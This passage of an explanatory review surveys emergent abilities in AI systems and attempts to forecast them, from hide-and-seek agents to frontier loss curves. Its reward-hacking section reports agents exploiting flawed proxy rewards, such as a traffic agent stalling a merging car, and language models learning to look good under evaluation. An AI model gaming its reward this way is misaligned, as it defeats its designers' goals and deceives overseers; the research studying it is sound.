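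In a simple model that comes close to the trend, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute then wins two thirds of the time, roughly as in Hex. If Hex works like this, agents improve by choosing from a larger pool of strategies, and no single insight matters much. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

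The curves show only the best agent at each level of compute, so they could hide jumps in individual runs, each of which followed a rough S-shape. Hex also has unusually simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work that found the same relation between Elo and compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also simple board games.

### Agents without an opponent

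In single-player games, researchers usually score an agent by its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) point out that return need not improve smoothly, and replace it with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach a given return. Intrinsic performance follows a power law in model size and in the amount of experience. But if doubling compute raises the best achievable return from 10 to 50, intrinsic performance only doubles, so it can't be used to predict the return after the next doubling.

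In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) use a version of Elo instead. They run every pair of agents on the same set of levels and count the higher return on each level as a win. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot, a space shooter, and by 224 points in Craftax, a survival game. They could extrapolate this trend to runs with up to a hundred times as much compute, which they could not do with the return itself.

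The result is encouraging for forecasting, but the rating treats a narrow win the same as a large one, so it can rise steadily while the return jumps. The overall trend in Craftax was also smooth even though, over part of the compute range, the best model size shrank as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

Simulated robots provide a clearer case of new behaviour. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained robots to reach goals, using networks with 4 to 1,024 layers. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for a four-legged robot in one maze and 64 for a humanoid in another. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards its goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall.

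These jumps are in both the score and the strategy. The score counts the time the robot spends near its goal, so getting most of the way there adds nothing to it, and a measure based on the remaining distance might have improved more smoothly. The vaulting would still be a sudden change in strategy. But the score and the strategy did not always change together. The 64-layer network was the first to score much better in the humanoid's maze, and it still tended to collapse at the wall.

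### Hide-and-seek

An agent can also face a new problem because another agent has changed. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI researchers had teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if not, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but this earned them nothing unless it helped them hide or seek. The hiders had the first 40 per cent of each episode to prepare.

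| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
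| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The jumps here are in strategy. The reward did not reliably show them because it depends on both teams, and it may not change at all if hiders and seekers improve equally. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to stop the seekers from riding boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. The researchers also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps. These distances changed with most of the strategies, but box riding increased them only slightly.

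No smooth measure predicted the seekers' next strategy. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy, and about 270 million episodes passed before the seekers learned to counter it.

Adaptation between opponents explains much of the timing. Seekers gain little from climbing ramps until hiders build shelters, and hiders have no reason to lock the ramps until seekers climb them. The agents' networks had 1.6 million parameters throughout, so larger models did not cause the changes. A scaling curve based on a fixed test would not show this kind of jump, because the test does not adapt to the agent.

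The experiment is weaker evidence for endless escalation. The researchers doubt that this environment has room for more than six stages. Box riding also relied on a quirk of the simulator that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the environment less. Computing scale mattered too, since training never converged when they cut the data in each update to a quarter or less of the usual amount.

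### Abrupt shifts into reward hacking

Agents can exploit flaws in their rewards as well as in their simulators. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. They compared each proxy with the true reward, which represented what the designers wanted. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

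One agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose twenty cars drive at 20 metres per second and letting one more join slows all of them to 18. Stopping the extra car raises the average to about 19, even counting its speed of zero, but that car never completes its commute.

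This is a jump in strategy that also shows in the true reward. Commuting time is a continuous quantity, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the drop. The proxy reward changed rapidly at the same network size, but it rose, so anyone watching only the proxy would have seen an improvement. Checking that the two rewards usually agreed would not have been enough either, because in most of the simulations they were strongly correlated even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference.

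Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector did at best slightly better than chance on at least one of five tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to make AI systems safe. The experiments support this for an overseer who can see only the proxy reward, but they don't show that someone who had compared the proxy value of both strategies beforehand couldn't have predicted the switch.

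Large language models may make the change harder to notice. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxy reward is a good guide to quality early in training. When it later stops being one, the model usually learns to look good under evaluation rather than failing completely.

### Legible text in generated images

Schaeffer and colleagues produced artificial jumps in image networks by choosing a harsh metric. People viewing generated images often apply a harsh metric anyway, since a sign with two wrong letters looks wrong.

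In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), Yu, Xu and colleagues trained Google's Parti at four sizes. Parti produces an image as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, much as a language model produces text. Given a prompt for a kangaroo with a sign saying "Welcome Friends!", the 20-billion-parameter model spelled the words correctly and the 3-billion-parameter model did not.

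The training loss improved smoothly with model size throughout this change. So did the FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones.

| Parameters | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The FID improved least in the last step, when the legible signs appeared, so it would have been a poor predictor of them.

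The evidence for a real jump is weak, though. It consists of a few sample images from models that differ nearly sevenfold in size. A separate ranking model also chose each image as the best of 16. If a generator spells a sign correctly 1 per cent of the time, a batch of 16 has a 15 per cent chance of containing a correct one. If it spells the sign correctly 10 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 81 per cent. Selection can therefore make a moderate improvement look like a new ability. Even the largest model was "hit-or-miss" and often got a few letters wrong.

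Changing how image generators receive text can improve their spelling, as can making them larger. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the problem to models that receive text without information about its individual letters. The paper's models that had this information spelled rare words correctly over 30 percentage points more often than competing models, despite training on far fewer examples.

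### Combinations of concepts in diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained small diffusion models to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue, and large or small. The training images showed only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one feature. The researchers then asked the models to draw the other four.

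The models drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, but made nearly everything red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, they could draw blue objects that differed from a training example by one feature. The small blue triangle, which differs by two, appeared suddenly around the fortieth.

Classifiers estimated the probability that each feature was right, and the score was the product of the three probabilities. For the small blue triangle, this score rose suddenly, while the average of the probabilities rose much more smoothly. Okawa and colleagues call the smoother curve deceptive, because an image matches the request only if every feature is right.

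Multiplication was only part of the cause. Colour improved much later than shape and size, and this held the combination back. A sharp rise in the product then mostly reflects a sharp rise in one component, as with the hard digit in a multiplication problem.

The paper also gives a formula for combinations in general. If a model has a probability p of learning each basic ability at each step, independently of the others, then the probability that it has learned all n abilities by step t is

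P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, a single ability has an even chance of being learned within 14 steps. An even chance of having learned all the required abilities takes 53 steps for ten abilities, 97 for a hundred and 142 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of abilities adds no more than about 45 steps, so the researchers expect an "explosion of capabilities" as training continues. This prediction depends heavily on every ability being equally easy to learn. If some are much rarer in the data, as in the quantization model, the rarest will delay every combination that needs it.

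A test on photographs of faces partly confirmed the pattern. The model generally learned combinations later when they were further from the training examples, but it learned one new combination before those it had trained on.

A follow-up, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), found that a model can gain an ability before ordinary prompts elicit it. At a certain point in training, researchers could make a model draw a new combination by intervening on its internal representations, but ordinary prompts only worked later. The paper suggests that generative models generally learn such hidden abilities suddenly and at consistent points in training. If so, tests that rely on prompts will date some abilities too late.

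## Attempts to predict emergent abilities in advance

A sudden new ability is less worrying if people can predict it from weaker models. Forecasting is a stricter test than fitting a smooth curve to known scores, because forecasters must commit to a number without using the larger model's result.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the easier version, some existing models already beat chance on a task, so researchers can extend the trend, whereas in the harder version every existing model is still at chance and there is no visible trend. Most of the successful forecasts so far are of the easier kind.

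### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For one of them, researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code shortly after training began. They fitted the usual power law plus an irreducible loss to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the forecast was accurate.

They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. This time the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

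−average of ln(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average is over problems. As with exact match, a steady trend in the logarithm can produce a steep climb in the pass rate itself.

OpenAI registered these predictions about GPT-4 before training finished, which makes them better evidence than most. But the researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, because they could estimate a pass rate only if every small model solved the problem at least once in many attempts. They sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and published the graph for the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short on the easiest group. The forecasts covered only problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally, so they do not show that anyone could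 have predicted success on a problem no small model had solved.

The report also gives an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $10 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $20 loses $7 on average, so it is a bad bet even if the person wins. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the task is misleading because good bets win and bad bets lose in all the solved examples in the prompt, so a model can learn to judge by the result. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so anyone who had extended the trend would have got the direction wrong. However, the task is not typical, because it came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse.

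### Sampling until a small model succeeds

OpenAI published few details of its method. Hu and colleagues attempted something similar with a published method, PassUntil, which samples answers from a model until one or two are correct and divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. They allowed up to about 100,000 attempts per question, so a small model's score was rarely zero.

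They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a separate curve to each question, and predicted the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. For questions too hard to give a usable success rate, they used the loss on the correct answer instead. The table gives their forecasts for two series of models, one trained only on code and the other on code and general text.

| Test | Training text | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
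|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and general text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the error of 0.05 per cent, but it is the best of four and probably partly luck. A simpler version of their method, which fitted one curve to the whole test, was 9 per cent off on the same task. The forecasts also didn't go far beyond the fitted models. Hu and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest one they had fitted. It still failed more than 99 per cent of the time on two of the tests, so they had predicted the start of the improvement and not the steep part.

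Their formula failed on five of eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples, where success rose faster and faster relative to the formula. They fitted curves to these results afterwards but did not predict them, and each test had only 20 questions.

Hu and colleagues prove that having several steps in a task, the usual explanation for a late acceleration, cannot cause one if the success rate on each step follows their formula. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest one limits performance, so progress slows relative to the formula. They suggest that the network may instead contain two circuits for the same task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster.

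For example, suppose one circuit succeeds 0.7, 1.8, 4.1 and 7.7 per cent of the time at four increasing model sizes, while the other almost never succeeds at the two smallest sizes but succeeds 1.1 and 26 per cent of the time at the two largest. If the model uses whichever circuit works better, it scores 0.7, 1.8, 4.1 and 26 per cent. A forecaster who had seen only the first three scores would expect the fourth to be about 8 per cent. Hu and colleagues did not look for such circuits inside their models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, but the example shows how a forecast that fits all the existing data well can still be badly wrong.

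### From compute to loss to score

Another common method predicts the score in two steps. Researchers use small models to estimate how loss falls with compute, and use existing models to estimate how the score rises as loss falls. Combining the two curves gives a predicted score for a model that has not been trained yet.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts accuracy separately for 17 tasks from a benchmark called CORE. For each task, it fits a power law to the loss on the correct answers and an S-shaped curve that converts that loss to accuracy, adjusted for guessing. It then combines the tasks into an overall score. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, it predicted an overall score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387. Averaging over many tasks probably helps, because errors on one can cancel errors on another.

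Predicting the loss is usually the more reliable step. In *Skaling* (2026), a new scaling formula predicted the loss of 112 expensive training runs from cheaper ones with an average error of 0.6 per cent, compared with about 2.3 per cent for the Chinchilla formula. Where the S-curve is steep, small errors in predicted loss can still cause large errors in the predicted score. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent at a loss of 2.0, and the score rises by 2.5 percentage points for every 0.01 fall in loss. A loss forecast that is 0.6 per cent too low would then give a predicted score of 53 per cent, and one that is 2.3 per cent too low would give 61.5 per cent.

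The S-curve is a bigger problem because, if every existing model scores at chance, the data do not show where the curve bends or how steeply it will rise. Many studies avoid this by using only models that are already past the bend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. Its average error was below three percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit the curve, but it fitted only models that scored at least five points above chance.

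*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formulas with a neural network that uses a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, 44 per cent lower than that of the usual S-curves. It picked the better of competing models about 77 per cent of the time. However, the method also relies on scores from earlier in training, which are much less informative while they are flat.

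Training after pretraining can also make scores harder to predict from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and training on human preferences can change scores substantially without changing pretraining compute.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Performance on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict, even though the tests need no long answers and researchers can read the probability of each option directly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve benchmarks to find out where the predictability disappears.

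To score a multiple-choice question, a researcher takes the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write, and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. The result is the right option's share. The model scores a point if that share is larger than any other option's.

If a model gives the right option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the other three options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly when one of them has 0.6. The probability of the right option is therefore not enough to predict the score, which also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

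A model can even get worse at a question while its loss on the right answer improves. Suppose that as the model grows, the probability it assigns to the right option rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the probability it assigns to a wrong option rises from 0.005 to 0.08. The right answer is four times as likely as before, but the model now chooses the wrong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. For about 90 per cent of the questions in a school science set, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. The proportion fell to 40 per cent when they instead used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. The Brier score, which some of the same researchers had recommended a year earlier as a smoother metric, did not restore the correlation, and accuracy lowered it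 further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

The further drop for accuracy is less informative than it looks, because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1. This limits its correlation with compute even if the model switches from wrong to right exactly once. If only the largest tenth of models get a question right, the rank correlation cannot exceed about 0.52, however predictable the switch is. This limit doesn't explain the fall from 90 to 40 per cent, because the right option's share can take any value from 0 to 1.

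These fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another makes no difference if both remain much less likely than the right one, but it can make the model answer wrongly if one of them is nearly as likely. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a scaling law to every option of every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which is encouraging, but for a given probability on the right option, the probabilities on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

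PassUntil, which uses repeated sampling to detect tiny improvements, does not help with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and this hides those improvements.

### How often downstream scaling laws hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit well. On the other 28, scores fell, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly improved.

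Sudden improvement was only one of the five irregular patterns, so the 39 per cent figure does not mean that the other 61 per cent of tasks are emergent. Some of the irregularity also came from how the experiments were run. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on the same ten tasks and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved steadily, while the other's scores went up and down. On the reading test BoolQ, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

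Even the text used to measure loss can change how models compare. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code, although the models and their test scores were the same.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, is more optimistic. It attributes many failures to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, to which small models are especially sensitive. The researchers fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with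 256 it accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters.

So some apparently unpredictable results may come from badly tuned small models. But this experiment was about loss, and predicting task scores also requires the second step. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out a more basic limit. Experiments on small models cannot by themselves show that a trend will continue, so someone has to train a larger model to find out.

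### Forecasts across public models

A single model family usually has only three to five models, too few to locate a sharp bend in performance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 public models from 21 families. Because these families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, the researchers compared models by benchmark scores rather than compute. They reduced each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks to three weighted combinations, which captured about 97 per cent of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80 per cent by itself.

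Their model has two parts:

S = θ · log(C) + ν

accuracy = σ(β · S + α)

S is the three combined scores, C is training compute and σ is a sigmoid function. The constants θ and ν differ between families, but β and α are the same for all of them. A family trained on better data may therefore reach a given S with less compute, but the same S should give the same accuracy on the new task in every family.

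Ruan and colleagues fitted the second part to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of the 30 others. They tested four of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and Persian question answering. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. Scores that had seemed to jump now followed steep but smooth curves, and the forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute. In many cases, the researchers could predict where scores would rise using models that did only slightly better than chance.

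They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, from the results of models that scored much lower. The same approach predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models, even though Wei and colleagues had also listed that technique as emergent.

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves and promised to test them on future models. By September they had tested them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts still matched the results well. This is good evidence against overfitting. But predicting a model's score on one test requires its scores on the others, so the model must already exist. To forecast an untrained model, they would also have to predict those other scores from compute, using data from a model family that may have only a few members.

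### Moving the jump into smaller models

Snell and colleagues took on the harder problem, in which every available model still performs at chance. They finetuned a small model, training it further on examples of the task. A finetuned model starts to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and finetuning on more examples raises that loss further. By measuring this shift, they could estimate the loss at which a model would start to succeed without finetuning.

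They describe the bend with

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the jump, A is the slope after it and E is the loss at which the rise begins. With D finetuning examples, that point is

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are constants. To get the forecast, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose α is 1 and the rise begins at a loss of 2.1 with 8,000 examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 125. Each eightfold cut lowers it by 0.1, so with five examples the rise should begin at about 1.75.

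"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its forecasting method on the OpenLLaMA family of open models. The researchers finetuned only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored at or close to chance on all four tests, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On every test, they predicted the loss at which the ability would emerge to within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could make the forecast. It still worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

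These forecasts are useful because better metrics alone would not have made the abilities predictable. Snell and colleagues still found a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the probability of the right answer.

But a margin of 0.1 is wide. According to the Chinchilla formula, a model with a loss of 2.10 needs about six times as much compute to reach 2.00. A forecast that barely fell within the margin could therefore misplace the jump by more than the longest lead, although many forecasts were closer. The leads are also short compared with the gaps between real models. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version.

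Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the three Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems. From finetuning these models, the researchers predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this at the time, because it would have required training a much larger model on the same data.

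*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models hints, instead of training them on the task, so that they score above zero. It then fits a curve that depends on both compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for the original test. The main results leave out model families in which no model, however large, scored above zero without hints. The paper treats those cases as trivial, but they would be a good test of whether the method predicts jumps that don't happen.

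### The order and timing of skills in training

These methods predict when models will become able to do a single task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026) examines whether many skills appear in a fixed order. It proposes an "implicit curriculum", in which models trained on different text learn skills in a similar order, with simple skills learned before the combinations that depend on them.

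The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 combinations, such as changing "run" to "running" and then to uppercase. They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 points in training, and counted a skill as learned when accuracy first passed 80 per cent. For any two models, the correlation between the order in which they learned the skills was 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81 across all 45 pairs. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

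A regular order helps a forecaster predict which ability is likely to come next, but not when. Some agreement was also to be expected because the tasks ranged from copying to arithmetic. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score. The drop isn't necessarily a flaw, since a weak model can reach most of its best score while still doing badly. Combinations usually came no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they came before at least one part.

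The researchers also predicted the whole learning curve of 26 combinations without using any of their scores. For each task, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered, and assumed that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. The predicted curves had an R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, and an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points. Because this R² is a squared correlation, a curve that is always 20 points too high can still get a perfect value. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose by 13.5 points.

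This shows that related skills develop together, but it is not yet an early-warning method. The researchers were reconstructing how the model had developed an ability, and they recorded activity only from prompts it answered correctly. The model must therefore already be able to do the task at least sometimes before the method can be used.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted a transition before it happened by watching for an attention head that forms earlier and that induction heads depend on. He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random seeds, so a formula based on the training settings, like Aoyama and colleagues', would give the same date for all of them. The date at which the earlier head formed predicted the order in which the models gained induction, with a correlation of 0.977. The typical warning was 975 steps, or about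 15 per cent of training.

Howe also designed an artificial language to fool this method by making the earlier head useful by itself. In ten runs where he had made induction impossible, the head still appeared, so the method gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule based on more of the mechanism gave none. He recorded every prediction before the data existed, so the usual complaint that such signals are found in hindsight does not apply. But the method works only when the mechanism is known, and Howe limits his claim to named abilities in small models.

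*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that chance can decide the result of a training run, based on Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. A forecast based on model size alone can therefore give at most the probability of a result, which is why forecasting individual runs matters.

### Known tasks and unknown abilities

All of these forecasts start with an ability that someone has already named, and nearly all need a test for it. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's pass rate because HumanEval already existed. Snell and colleagues also need training examples of the task, often a few hundred, and Howe needs to know which circuit comes first. These forecasts don't cover abilities that nobody has thought of. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, for example, the researchers had no test for riding on boxes because they didn't expect the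 agents to do it.

Ruan and colleagues' results offer some hope, because three numbers calculated from other tests predicted models' scores on agent tests. An unfamiliar ability may therefore also follow general ability if it draws on the same skills as existing tests, but it could still be a surprise if it depends on something those tests do not measure.

A model's loss may also help predict its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". If so, a developer could learn what a large model can do by studying a small model trained for a long time to the same loss. This method doesn't work for a model that reaches a lower loss than any before it, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

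In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before starting large training runs. That would give people warning of dangerous abilities if tests for them exist and smaller models sometimes pass those tests. Developers would have to discover other abilities by examining the finished model, even if they had forecast its loss accurately.

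## Loss and capabilities in frontier models, 2022 to 2026

Developers rarely publish the loss of their most capable models, so research on loss and ability has mostly used smaller or older ones. OpenAI released loss curves covering several years of its models in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December. The curves let outsiders check whether abilities at the frontier appeared as loss fell, and whether loss stayed on trend.

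### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The curve shows the log-perplexities of base models (models that have only been pretrained) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. He matches several loss levels to what models could do. He argues that prompting, reinforcement learning and similar techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, and he proposed that companies agree on loss levels they will not pass until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

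| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the true token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving one open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet seen |

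The middle column is the geometric average of the token probabilities, *e* raised to the power of minus the loss. Its values are close together, but small differences compound over a long output. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical token only 16 per cent more likely, but it makes a 100-token passage of average difficulty about three million times as likely (*e*<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.3 million). Real programs and proofs can be written in many ways, so success at writing them need not rise that fast, but a modest fall in loss could still make a large difference to long tasks.

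The size of this fall also depends on E, the loss that no model can remove, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows its value for such data. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37 per cent of the excess loss if E were 0.50 for OpenAI's code, and 58 per cent if it were 0.65. In Arora and Goyal's theory, halving the excess makes a model as good at pairs of skills as it had been at single ones, so whether OpenAI's models have passed such a point since GPT-4 depends on E. Pachocki expects small reductions to bring larger gains as the loss approaches E.

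### The bend in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR, a research group that tests frontier models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 of the company's models. It fits two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the lines meet in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at between four and ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

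The curve bends rather than dropping suddenly, and it plots loss against time rather than compute. If the compute used in OpenAI's training runs suddenly grew much faster in 2026, the loss could bend on METR's graph while following its scaling law exactly. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help to settle this. Increased spending on compute may not fully explain the falling loss, at least at Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better data and methods could therefore explain much of the fall, but the FLOP figures don't show how much either contributed.

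The size of the speed-up depends as much on the flat part of the curve as on the steep part, and would have been half as large if the earlier slope had been 0.044 a year instead of 0.022. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He attributes OpenAI's progress over that period almost entirely to post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

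In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an undramatic explanation for this pattern, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company applied this backlog of research and then used its accumulated computing power in a few successively larger training runs. The timing is plausible, since the biggest runs take an estimated three to four months and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

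If gw is right, the decline in loss of 0.156 a year is a temporary catch-up rate. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. AI Impacts' measure doesn't count a stall followed by catching up as a discontinuity, though here the trend before the stall is based on little more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Progress from a backlog would slow once the backlog was used up, whereas Pachocki expects AI to contribute to pretraining research and thinks this could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances as early as 2027.

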